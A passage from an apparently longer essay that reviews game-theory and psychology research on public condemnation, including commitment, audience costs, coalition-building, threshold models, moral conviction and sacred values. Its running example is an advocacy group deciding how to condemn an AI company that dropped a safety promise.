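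This risk makes commitment worthwhile only when the other side is unlikely to commit too. Suppose that two flexible sides get 50 each, that a side which commits against a flexible one gets 60 and leaves it 40, and that both get nothing if both commit. If the other side commits with probability *r*, committing brings 60(1 − *r*) on average and staying flexible brings 40*r* + 50(1 − *r*), so committing is better only when *r* is below 20%. An advocacy group should therefore find out whether the executives have already told their staff and shareholders that they will stand firm, and consider whether a denunciation would provoke them into saying so.

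A deadlock may not last if players can break a public pledge, but only at a high penalty. Dutta (2024) built a model of this kind on Schelling's theory. The players either agree at once on compatible demands or make incompatible ones, which leads to a delay and then to concessions that carry this penalty.

Anger can also make the target irrational in the same way as the condemner. Schelling admits that his house buyer's bet could fail if it enraged the seller, who might keep the house out of spite, like the responder who turns down 29.

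### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways political leaders can make a threat believable. They can sink costs by spending something they will not get back whatever happens, for instance by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by taking a public stand, which creates audience costs, the loss of standing with observers that they would suffer if they backed down.

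Only tying hands changes what the speaker will want to do later. Suppose the company has refused the advocacy group's demand, and continuing the campaign would leave the group 2 worse off than giving up. If the group has spent 5 on advertisements, it still does better to give up, because the money is gone either way. The spending may, however, convince the company that the group cares about the issue. If the group has instead tied its hands, so that giving up would lose it 5 in donations, it does better to continue.

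In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. A leader who ties her hands loses nothing if the other side gives way, while one who sinks costs has already incurred them. But tying hands also creates a higher risk of war, because a leader who would lose too much by retreating must fight if the other side stands firm.

Public condemnation mostly ties hands, since a charge of betrayal is easy to make but damaging to back down from. The group may also suffer an immediate loss, such as losing access to the company's executives, which it bears however the dispute ends. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that the result can change when one action both imposes an immediate loss and ties hands. Mobilising an army costs money at once, but it also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting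 more attractive later. Bluffing is possible in his model, so an opponent can't assume that anyone who sends such a signal means it.

The argument also depends on an audience that would notice a retreat and object to it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite research suggesting that audience costs may be ineffective as signals in international politics. Campaign groups probably vary a good deal in how their supporters would react. A foundation that follows the negotiations closely might be pleased with a partial deal, whereas thousands of small donors who joined because of the word "betrayal" might see the same deal as another betrayal. If the executives know nothing about the group's donors, they will not realise that the group has tied its hands, and it will have given up its flexibility for nothing.

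### Why the target needs a way out

Even a threat that everyone believes will fail if the target expects to suffer whatever it does. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Cebul and colleagues quote, Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't." Political scientists call such a promise an assurance. A target that cares only about its own losses complies when:

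(damage when refusing) − (damage that remains after complying) > (cost of complying)

Suppose condemnation will do the company 10 units of damage if it refuses to restore its promise, and restoring it would cost 4. If 2 units of damage would remain after it complied, complying prevents 8, which is more than it costs, so the company complies. If 7 would remain, complying prevents only 3, so the company refuses, although the threat is just as severe. Harsher condemnation can therefore make a target less likely to comply. If stronger language raised the damage from refusing to 14, but raised the damage remaining after compliance from 2 to 11, complying would again prevent only 3.

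This gives condemners a practical reason to condemn an act rather than a person's character. A group that says "the company broke its promise and should restore it" has told the company how to end the complaint. If the group says that the company's leaders are liars, restoring the promise will not clear them, and listeners may take the new promise for another lie. An attack on character can still succeed if it does enough damage. If the company would suffer damage of 15 by refusing and 9 would remain after it complied, complying would save it 6, and it would give way. But accusations about character are harder to withdraw, so more of the damage is likely to remain.

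Cebul and colleagues tested the importance of assurances in a survey of 1,028 Americans in 2018. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025 on a Chinese demand that it recognise China's sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept to an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Reading that China had kept to the agreement made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand, and it did not make China's threat less believable. Telling respondents that China had military superiority in the region made them believe the threat more and the assurance less. The effect on belief in the threat was about twice as large, so overall they became more willing to concede.

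The way members of the public respond to an imagined crisis is only a rough guide to how governments behave, and a poorer guide to how companies do. Experiments with angry negotiators and the record of shaming governments are more direct evidence of how targets behave. Still, real disputes between states fit the theory. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly reports that coercive demands by strong states succeed only a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply. After the first Gulf War, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq had gone from carrying out 20% of the weapons inspectors' demands to 70% without getting anything in return. Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi, by contrast, gave up his nuclear programme after the United States assured him in 2003 that it would not press for his removal. Cebul and colleagues note that the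 United States arguably broke its word when it intervened against him in 2011, which probably made later assurances of this kind harder to believe.

A growing campaign faces a similar difficulty. The group that started it can withdraw its statement, but it cannot call off the organisations that joined later or make thousands of strangers delete their posts. As more people take part, they can do more damage to the company, but it becomes harder for anyone to promise that the campaign will stop.

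*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* uses a game model to argue that threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when there would be war without them. Similarly, a company needs no explicit promise from its critics if it already expects them to lose interest once it complies, perhaps because they have done so before. If the company has reason to doubt this, the critics can publicly state their terms for ending the campaign. They would then lose face if they carried on after the company had met those terms, so audience costs would support their assurance as well as their threat.

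### Burning bridges

A condemner who can never settle with the target cannot offer it any assurance, but allies may value that inability to settle. Supporters of a cause often worry that their leaders will trade it away for money or influence. In *Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made*, Okada and Buttrick (2025) propose that politicians can calm this worry by offending their opponents so badly that nobody on the other side will work with them. Dolan (2025) reports in *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* that the idea came from Oz's 2022 Republican campaign for the US Senate, in which he posted messages that seemed bound to put off moderate voters.

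The two researchers ran three experiments with 1,742 American conservatives, who judged social media posts by fictional Republican candidates. The first compared inflammatory pro-gun posts with civil ones, many of which offered "thoughts and prayers" after a mass shooting. It also varied whether the candidate had a conventional Republican background or a more liberal one. The inflammatory candidates seemed less willing to compromise with Democrats, especially to participants who expected the posts to offend liberals. This made some of the candidates seem more trustworthy to participants who disliked Democrats. A candidate's post mattered more than his background, so an offensive post could partly make up for a liberal past.

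The second experiment examined participants' feelings about Democratic politicians more closely. Those with the most negative feelings tended to trust the inflammatory candidates and say they would vote for them. Conservatives with neutral or warm feelings preferred the civil candidates. Buttrick told Dolan that Oz's approach may have made sense in the Republican primary, although Oz lost the general election.

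The third experiment fits the theory poorly. Both posts firmly opposed gun control and differed only in tone. Participants again thought the inflammatory candidate less willing to compromise, but they trusted him less than the civil one and were less likely to say they would vote for him. Some of the trust in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the candidate's firm position on guns, and little or none from the insult. An advocacy group that wants to convince its donors that it will not sell out might do as well by making a clear demand in polite language, and the company would still have someone to negotiate with.

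### Anger and disgust as warnings

People who see someone's outrage also form expectations about what that person will do next, and these depend on whether they see mainly anger or mainly disgust. In *Beyond Outrage* (Fan, Molho and colleagues, 2023), participants saw the face and heard the voice of someone reacting to a moral violation. They then rated on a seven-point scale how likely that person was to attack the offender directly, such as by hitting him, or indirectly, such as by spreading negative information about him.

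The first study did not describe the violation. Its 800 participants rated direct aggression at 4.57 for an angry person and 3.63 for a disgusted one, but their ratings of indirect aggression were almost the same, at 4.18 and 4.22. Because participants might have imagined different offences for the two emotions, a second study with 1,630 people described the offence. The gap in direct aggression shrank to 3.90 against 3.51, and there was still no clear difference in indirect aggression. A third study with 1,100 people confirmed that the two emotions led to different expectations. Anger therefore works as a warning of confrontation. People expect less confrontation from a disgusted person than from an angry one, but not much more gossip.

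The difference may affect whether a target believes it can end the hostility. Fan and colleagues describe a theory in which anger serves to change an offender's behaviour, while disgust helps bystanders condemn him together and share the burden of punishing him. They also cite evidence that disgust responds more than anger to signs of bad character. An executive facing an angry critic might reasonably ask what the critic wants, but one facing a disgusted critic may conclude that people will avoid and disparage him whatever he does, which leaves him less reason to comply. None of the three studies tested whether offenders are less likely to give way to disgust, because they asked observers to predict aggression.

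## Outrage as a way of choosing the same side

A large company can usually ignore one angry critic, however sincere, but not several hundred who act together. On the coordination view, condemnation is mainly a way to bring those critics together. The condemner addresses the target but needs bystanders to join in, and each bystander wants to know what the others will do before she takes a side.

### Why bystanders want to agree

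*A solution to the mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) describes the problem a bystander faces when two people she knows are quarrelling and both want her support. Backing either one will damage her relationship with the other. How much more she loses depends on which side the other bystanders take, because evenly matched sides fight longer and harder. Suppose ten bystanders each lose 1 for every bystander on the opposing side. If they split five against five, each loses 5, for a total of 50. If they split nine against one, the nine lose 1 each and the one loses 9, for a total of 18. If all ten take the same side, the total is 0. A bystander may therefore care more about siding with the rest than about who wins.

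Bystanders could all back the disputant with the higher status. That would keep them together, but powerful people would learn that they win every quarrel and could more easily exploit everyone below them. Bystanders could instead back their friends. That keeps any one person from dominating, but the disputants have different friends, so the sides tend to be even. DeScioli cites ethnographic studies of small societies without police, where trivial squabbles grew into brawls among hundreds of people as relatives and friends joined in.

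DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgment avoids both problems. Bystanders side against whoever acted more wrongfully, so they all choose the same side without always favouring the same people. If they share a rule against theft, for example, they all back a farmer when a chief steals from him, but they all turn against the farmer if he later steals.

For bystanders trying to choose the same side, agreeing on a rule matters more than which rule they agree on. DeScioli points out that a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share would lead bystanders to blame opposite people in the same quarrel over food, but either rule would keep the bystanders on the same side. The theory therefore allows for harmful rules. It also explains why people argue so much about morality, since whoever gets a rule accepted will win later disputes of that kind.

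DeScioli's evidence comes mostly from cases where moral judgment departs from concern for others' welfare. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. If this judgment were only a crude way of protecting people, participants should resist killing a brother at least as strongly as killing a stranger. In an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers. In another experiment, when someone might punish them, people were more likely to do harm by failing to act. These results suggest that moral rules are more than a crude way of protecting people and that people anticipate condemnation, but they do not show that bystanders use the rules to choose the same side.

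The strategy also fails when bystanders hold different rules. *The Moral Sword*, a later paper that develops the theory, calls condemnation a gamble that risks punishing innocent people and inflaming hostility between factions. If half the bystanders think the AI company's broken promise is the worst offence, and half think it would be worse to let a less careful rival take the lead, a denunciation may split them evenly.

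### Recruiting a coalition

In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides (2010) argue that human morality grew partly out of an older ability to form coalitions, groups whose members act together for a common goal and share the benefits. Three people can usually defeat two, so anyone who could quickly gather allies around a shared grievance had a large advantage. But potential allies must all settle on one project out of countless possible ones.

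A shocking event can lead people to choose the same side. When members of a group see an outsider harm one of their own, they all have the same experience at once and can see one another's reactions. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this may be why people show emotion almost involuntarily. Others can tell from an angry face how someone has understood the event and what he is ready to do. ProSocial World's *Adaptationism and the Study of Political Behavior* gives the example of the broad coalition that formed quickly against the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States found it much harder to assemble one against Iraq, when there was no comparable shared outrage. But the two wars differed in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

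If outrage exists to gather allies, people should feel it most about offences that are easy to agree on. Tooby and Cosmides predict more outrage at actions than at omissions, because everyone is always failing to do many things and a crowd will struggle to agree on which failure to condemn. In the AI example, a company that withdraws a safety promise has done something specific on a particular day. A rival that never made a promise may be taking the same risk, but it has given critics much less to point to. If condemnation falls mainly on the company that promised, other companies may learn not to make promises.

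A condemner also has to give strangers a reason to care. The complaint "They broke their word to us" appeals mostly to the speaker's friends, while the rule "No company should drop a safety promise without putting something equally strong in its place" could appeal to anyone who might rely on such a promise. Tooby and Cosmides argue that complaints tend to become general rules as they spread, because each new supporter asks how the rule would affect them. A condemner loses support if people notice that he applies the rule only when it suits him.

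A coalition's success is poor evidence that its target did wrong. Many people could have acted to prevent a disaster, so accusers have plenty of choice about whom to blame. Tooby and Cosmides think people use that choice to blame their rivals. An accusation also discourages the target's friends from helping, because anyone who defends the accused can seem to be defending the offence.

### When joining is worth the risk

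Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sign a letter that condemns the company. If enough colleagues sign, the letter leads to a hearing and she gains 3. If too few sign, she annoys a large employer without getting a hearing and loses 2. If *p* is the chance that enough others sign, her average gain from signing is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is more than 40%.

Nobody signs if she and her colleagues all put the chance at 30%, but everybody does if they all put it at 60%, even though the company has behaved the same way in both cases. A public denunciation can therefore matter a great deal without changing anyone's opinion of the company, provided it changes what people expect of one another. Those expectations can be wrong, partly because people misjudge how outraged others are.

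Outrage can also change the stakes. If the legislator is angry enough to take some satisfaction in a failed protest, her loss might fall from 2 to 1, and she would sign whenever the chance of success was above 25%. The company can increase her loss by threatening to fund a challenger to anyone who signs. If her loss rises to 6, she needs a chance of more than 67%.

Legislators differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He called this number a person's threshold, the point where she expects to gain more than she loses by acting.

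Ten employees are deciding whether to sign an open letter. Each will sign once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would sign, because everyone else would need at least two signatures. An outsider who saw the two letters would probably conclude that one workplace was furious and the other indifferent, even though the average threshold is 4.5 in one and 4.6 in the other.

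For everyone to join, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less, for every *L* from 0 to one below the size of the group. The second workplace fails this test at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which a hundred people would each act if just one other person did, but nobody acts because they are all waiting.

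Real people are less rigid than Granovetter's model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model, which used groups of a hundred, but gave each person some chance of acting before reaching their threshold or holding back after it. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 had a 45% chance of joining when only one person had acted. This small change removed most of the unpredictability, because a single missing threshold no longer stopped everyone else. Groups with no one willing to act first sometimes started by chance. Anger might have a similar effect if it makes people act a little before they judge it safe.

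In both versions, a campaigner may gain more by winning over the second and third signatories than by making the most reluctant people slightly less reluctant. The potential second and third signatories also have to hear about the first signature, since an employee who is willing to sign second won't sign if she thinks nobody else has.

### Why the statement has to be public

Telling people the same news one at a time can fail to produce joint action even if every one of them receives it. Suppose that six officials would each gain 3 from a successful joint protest and lose 2 from a failed one, and that it succeeds only if all six take part. Each has read a private email about the company's decision and thinks there is an 80% chance that any one colleague has read it too. The chance that all five others have read it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each official needs at least a 40% chance of success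 to make protesting worthwhile, so all six stay silent.

More private messages may not help. If someone phones an official to tell her that the other five have read the email, she still doesn't know whether they got the same call. If she thinks they are still in doubt, she expects them to stay silent and does the same. An announcement at a meeting that all six attend solves this, because each can see the others hearing it. The political scientist Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* Tooby and Cosmides cite, used this idea to explain public ceremonies and some mass advertising, which let people in an audience know that others are watching too. Common knowledge makes a joint protest possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the officials will all hold back if each expects the others to.

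Tooby and Cosmides argue that no brain could hold, or needs to hold, the endless series of thoughts that common knowledge strictly requires. People respond to cues that others have understood a situation as they have, such as shared attention or a matching expression, and act together once the cues are strong enough. This gives outrage an advantage over a calm announcement. A memo read aloud at the meeting would show the officials that everyone had heard the news, while a gasp round the table would also show them that everyone thought it was bad.

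### Punishing only in company

Someone who punishes alone faces the target's retaliation alone, so it helps to know beforehand who else will join in. In most earlier models of how cooperation evolved, people punished cheats automatically and separately. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models people who can check whether others will join in before they punish.

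Their main example uses groups of 18 who interact for 25 rounds on average. In each round, members can contribute to a common project. Each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the whole group, so the contributor gets back only a ninth of what she put in. Before the first round, those who are willing to punish non-contributors signal it, which lowers their own payoff. A punisher with a threshold of three contributes and punishes if at least three others have signalled, and otherwise does neither.

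Punishers each lose much less when they act together. If contributing lowers a member's payoff by 1, a lone punisher would lose 1.5 each time he punished someone, whereas four acting together would lose about 0.09 each. The other members start to contribute once they have been punished. With a threshold of three, as few as four of the 18 members need to punish, and groups achieved about two-thirds of the gains available with higher thresholds.

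A willing punisher gains only when his participation brings the number of punishers up to what is needed. If too few others signal, he gives something up to signal and gets nothing in return. If there are more than enough punishers, he could have stayed out and enjoyed the same cooperation. This makes it hard for coordinated punishment to get started. When Boyd and colleagues formed groups at random, a few willing punishers seldom met enough others like themselves, and they died out. They could spread from small numbers when group members were slightly related and a contribution produced four times what the contributor gave up, but not when it produced only twice what he gave up.

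The model describes small groups of foragers over many generations, so it cannot forecast how a modern campaign will go. But it does show a weakness in coalitions that form through angry words. The signal has to be hard enough to send that it deters people who would call for punishment and then leave it to others. A thousand furious posts may come from people who will do nothing more. Ten universities give one another much stronger evidence that they will act if each promises to end a contract with the company on condition that the other nine do so.

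### The case for selective outrage

People who could punish any wrong still have to choose which ones to pursue, and others often accuse them of choosing unfairly. Piovarchy and Siskind use public goods games, in which players decide whether to put money into a common pot, to defend some of this selectiveness. Say four players have 10 each, and the organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, they end up with 20 each. If one keeps his money, he gets 25 and the others get 15. If only one contributes, she ends up with 5 and the others get 15. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by keeping his money, but if they all keep it they stay at 10.

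Many people contribute only while enough others do, so cooperation is fragile in the same way as the protests in Granovetter's model. If one person stops contributing after seeing three others cheat, he becomes the fourth cheat, and four may be enough to make someone else stop. Penalties can keep cheating from spreading, but only if they are likely enough to deter people.

A simple example shows the advantage of concentrating on one norm. Suppose breaking either of two rules gains an offender 4, the penalty is 10, and volunteers can penalise two people a month. Four people are tempted to break the first rule and twenty the second. If the volunteers enforce only the first rule, each of the four faces a 50% chance of the penalty, an average loss of 5, and does better to obey. If the volunteers instead penalise one offender under each rule, the chances fall to 25% and 5%, and everyone who is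 tempted does better to break the rule.

To establish the second rule, the volunteers would need to be able to penalise more than eight of the twenty at once. Piovarchy and Siskind suggest that a community might make such an effort temporarily. Once few people break the rule, a handful of enforcers can maintain it, and the rest can return to other work.

They apply the argument to Syria. In 2013, many Americans were outraged when the Syrian government killed people with chemical weapons, although it had killed far more by other means with much less protest. A rule against killing civilians without a legitimate reason leads to endless argument about which reasons are legitimate, and outsiders rarely have the information to decide. Governments with conflicting interests can agree much more easily that someone has used a chemical weapon. Outrage at the clearer breach may therefore protect more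 people, even if the individual deaths are no worse.

Piovarchy and Siskind accept that few outraged people are thinking about any of this, but reply that people do notice whether a norm is well known and whether others are angry too, and that these are often good reasons to expect outrage to work. They also warn that someone accused of selective outrage may stop objecting to the first wrong instead of starting to object to the second. They recommend challenging a person's motives only when there is evidence of bad motives besides the selectiveness. They admit that they cannot estimate how much real selective outrage fits their model.

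The defence works better for choosing between norms than for choosing between offenders. If the advocacy group denounces one company for dropping a promise and ignores a rival that did the same, onlookers may suspect the group of favouring the rival. They then have less reason to use the rule to decide which side to take.

### Waiting for others to agree

In a 2016 post, *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness*, Siskind, who blogs as Scott Alexander, gave advice that seems to conflict with this. He argued that people who want to punish some kind of conduct should first get their community to agree on a rule against it, and stay civil in the meantime. The joining game shows one reason to wait, since a person who attacks an offender alone runs the full risk of retaliation and probably changes little. Also, if everyone punished whatever they privately thought wrong, nobody could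 know in advance what was safe to do.

The two positions largely agree about old, widely accepted norms. A community has already coordinated its meanness around these, and Piovarchy and Siskind mostly defend outrage in such cases. The positions differ over new norms. Piovarchy and Siskind allow in a footnote that a small group might use outrage to bring the wider community round to its view, whereas the blog post advises winning the argument first. Most people agree that a company should keep its public promises, but there is no such agreement that it is wrong to build more powerful AI at all. The advice to wait is therefore a stronger objection to stigmatising AI developers as such than to condemning a company for breaking its promises.

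A protest never begins if everyone waits for someone else to start it. Boyd and colleagues' model suggests a way to go first without attacking anybody. The advocacy group could state that the company was wrong to drop its promise, and that it will stop recommending the company to graduates if twenty other organisations do the same. Onlookers would learn what the group thinks and how much support it needs. Public criticism hurts in itself, so even this statement is a mild punishment, but it is less likely to start a feud than accusing the company of lying. Piovarchy and Siskind acknowledge that feuds are a danger when penalties seem excessive or illegitimate.

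### Condemning before the majority is known

People often denounce something within minutes of hearing about it, though if they condemn in order to end up with the majority, they should first find out where the majority stands. Defenders of the side-taking theory can reply that a shared rule makes this unnecessary, just as drivers don't need to ask each day which side of the road to use. Someone who condemns a theft at once may have learned the majority's view years ago. *Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing* draws a related prediction from the theory, that people treat what others publicly do as a cue to what is moral.

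Tooby and Cosmides describe early disapproval, when there is no settled rule, as a way of testing whether others agree. Someone can say "That seems a bit off, doesn't it?" and drop the matter if they don't. Tooby and Cosmides also expect people to check general sentiment before committing themselves in public. This explains cautious criticism better than it explains a furious denunciation on an issue that nobody has discussed before.

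The theory has most trouble explaining someone who condemns what she knows almost everyone around her accepts, such as an early opponent of slavery in a slaveholding town. She may care more about a smaller circle that shares her view, or hope to start a change that others will join later. Either could be true of a particular person. But if the theory can explain condemnation that follows the majority, anticipates it or defies it, none of these patterns is evidence for it.

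Tooby and Cosmides predict that people feel more outrage when they know that others share the value at stake. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that nearly everyone condemns an act and telling others that opinion is divided. If the first group were no more outraged, that would be evidence against the theory. More outrage wouldn't confirm it, because participants might have taken the agreement as evidence that the act was wrong. Comparing what participants say in public with what they say anonymously would help, since only public condemnation puts them on a side. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Jordan and Rand's experiments suggest that people keep habits suited to an audience even when no one is watching.

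## Why condemnation can fail to persuade

A public denunciation that unites bystanders also reaches its target and the target's sympathisers, and sceptics think it does more harm among them than campaigners notice. People resent pressure and defend their self-image. Those who come to see an issue as moral become less willing to compromise on it, and in some disputes they treat any offer of a deal as a bribe.

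### Resentment and self-defence

Psychologists use the word reactance for the mixture of anger and hostile thoughts that people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom. A reader who notices that a writer is pushing him towards a conclusion may resist to show that he can still make up his own mind. The push may even backfire and move him the other way. For example, a smoker who has half decided to give up may light a cigarette because his sister has told him to stop.

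People also defend their self-image, even when nobody is giving them orders. An executive who reads that his new policy makes an accident more likely can agree and admit a mistake. If he reads that the policy is a betrayal, he can agree only by accepting that he betrays people. He will want much stronger evidence for that, and he has a motive to look for faults in the writer.

The Anger Activism Model predicts that angry messages will work only on people who already agree, and that opponents will direct their anger at the messenger. Skurka (2024), in *Harnessing Anger to Persuade*, tested this on 1,244 American adults with articles about the marketing of sugary drinks to children. Participants first rated the idea of stricter regulation of soda companies. Some then read that the industry knew it was harming children and did so deliberately. Others read a milder version that cast doubt on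 whether the companies knew about or intended the harm, and the rest read no accusation. Skurka also varied whether the article proposed solutions, and whether it presented them as a way to punish the companies. Participants who got neither an accusation nor a solution read about a migratory bird.

Opponents of regulation were angrier with the writers after the strong accusation than after no accusation, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, while supporters showed no such rise. Yet opponents also said they were slightly more likely to sign a petition or contact an official about childhood obesity, by 0.28 points on another seven-point scale. The accusation did not change what supporters intended to do, or either group's support for the proposed policies. Evidence that the policies would work raised support from 4.66 to about 5 out of 7, whether or not the article also promised to punish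 the companies.

The opponents' greater willingness to act could easily be a fluke, since it was barely statistically significant and Skurka had not preregistered the prediction. The accusation was also fairly weak, raising average anger at the industry only from 2.84 to 3.43 out of 7. And the participants who disliked regulation were ordinary members of the public, not soda executives with reputations to protect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hostile onlookers than about targets. Research on angry bargaining partners and shamed governments is more informative about targets. The experiment still counts against the common assumption that people who are annoyed by a message must have rejected it.

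### Moral conviction

Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe two people who are both against eating meat, one because she thinks meat production is immoral and the other because he dislikes the taste. He might eat a sausage to please his host, but she would probably refuse. Her attitude is a moral conviction, meaning she sees the issue as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how closely their position on an issue is connected to their core moral beliefs and to their beliefs about right and wrong. People can care intensely about an issue without holding a moral conviction about it. For example, someone can have strong feelings about where the council puts a bus stop without thinking that people who prefer another street are immoral.

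Luttrell and Togans cite research showing that people with stronger moral convictions keep more distance from those who disagree with them, feel more animosity towards them and are less willing to compromise. They are also more likely to take political action, so campaigners might want such supporters.

*No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found in three studies that people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them, and gave up money to avoid benefiting the other side. Ryan offered participants a few dollars on condition that a campaign group opposing their view on Social Security, the US state pension, also received a donation. The most common choice was to take nothing. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to refuse, though the link weakened once Ryan allowed for how extreme their views were. Social Security is mainly an economic issue,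 so people can apparently moralise taxes and benefits as well as issues like abortion.

Ryan measured convictions that people already had, and people with strong convictions may be stubborn for other reasons. His studies therefore cannot show that campaigners make people less willing to compromise by persuading them that an issue is a moral one. To test this, researchers have to give people different arguments at random and then measure their willingness to compromise.

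### Moral and practical arguments compared

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, compared moral and practical messages against new technologies in three online experiments with American adults. The first experiment concerned technology for monitoring crime, and the other two concerned algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire. The moral messages described the technology as harmful or biased or, in one version, as a threat to liberty. The practical messages described it as expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description.

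In the first two experiments, participants gave their views a week before they read the message and again afterwards. In the third, they gave them only afterwards. The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If *d* is 0.44, a random member of the higher group will score above a random member of the lower group about 62% of the time. This falls to about 55% if *d* is 0.16, and to 50% if there is no difference.

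| Experiment | Message | Effect on support for the technology | Effect on moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Moral, about harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Moral, about liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590 people) | Moral | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,015 people) | Moral | −0.78 | +0.55 |
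| | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

All the figures compare readers of a message with the control group. Moral arguments clearly persuaded people, about as well as practical ones did. But readers of the moral messages also came to see their position more as a matter of right and wrong, while readers of the practical messages came to see it less that way. The exception is the −0.10 in the surveillance experiment, which is small enough to be due to chance.

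The third experiment also examined compromise. Participants considered two candidates for mayor who both shared their opinion of the algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that did not fit that opinion, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Readers of the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate more than the control group did (*d* = 0.22) and more than readers of the practical message did (*d* = 0.16). Support for the candidate who would negotiate hardly varied between the groups. A similar question about working for two managers gave mixed results.

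Participants then played a real-money game adapted from *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*. The researchers told each participant that their partner held the opposite opinion of the algorithm. The two chose from six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and reached a deal only if they chose the same one. Each policy gave the partner a different share of the payoff, from nothing to all of it, so a participant could compromise by choosing a policy that gave the partner more. The moral message made participants less willing to compromise, and they offered less than the control group did (*d* = −0.16). Readers of the practical message offered about as much as the control group.

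Anger and disgust may be part of the reason. People who received the moral messages felt more of both than the control group did, and those who felt more disgust also reported stronger moral conviction. Anger showed the same link in only one of the two experiments that measured it. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests how moral conviction might grow but doesn't demonstrate it.

Moral language can make supporters less willing to compromise, a drawback that a campaigner could easily miss because it appears only when somebody proposes a deal. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators support a bill to make AI safety promises binding, and either a moral or a practical campaign would win over 10 more. The two campaigns would look equally effective in polls. Then a committee chair agrees to let through only a weaker version. If 2 of the 55 supporters reject the weaker bill after a practical campaign,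 it passes with 53 votes, but if 6 reject it after a moral campaign, it fails with 49.

The real effects on compromise were small, and each participant read only one message. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also caution that surveillance technology and hiring algorithms are less politicised than issues such as abortion, where people may react differently. The messages also didn't denounce anyone the way a public condemnation does. *Toward a Better Understanding of Attitude Moralization Within Intergroup Contexts* (Leal, van Zomeren and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what a named villain might add. In four experiments with 701 people in total, participants moralised an issue more when members of another group whom they saw as immoral violated their values than when people they saw as moral did. Anger, outrage, disgust and contempt statistically accounted for the difference. A campaign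 that portrays the company's leaders as wicked may therefore leave its own supporters less willing to settle than one that accuses decent people of a bad decision.

### When an offer becomes an insult

People refuse some exchanges no matter how much they are offered. A guest who offers his hosts $50 for dinner will probably offend them, and $500 would be worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for money or another ordinary benefit a taboo trade-off. In laboratory studies, mostly with American students and imaginary cases, such proposals made people angry. But the students gave way so easily that some researchers called their values "pseudosacred" and expected people to compromise once the benefits were large enough.

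Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this idea on people with much more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the concessions they were asked about, but only some ruled them out no matter how much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% took this absolute view of giving up land. Among the students, 54% took it on Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees took it on the right of return.

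The researchers randomly assigned each participant to react to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, there would be two states, and Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was almost entirely symbolic because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

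Participants who did not hold an absolute view opposed the deal less when it came with a material benefit, as an economist would expect. The material benefit made those who did hold an absolute view angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic concession had the opposite effect on them. Among students with absolute views, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among the settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Participants did not think the symbolic concession made the deal more likely to work, so better prospects of peace do not explain the change.

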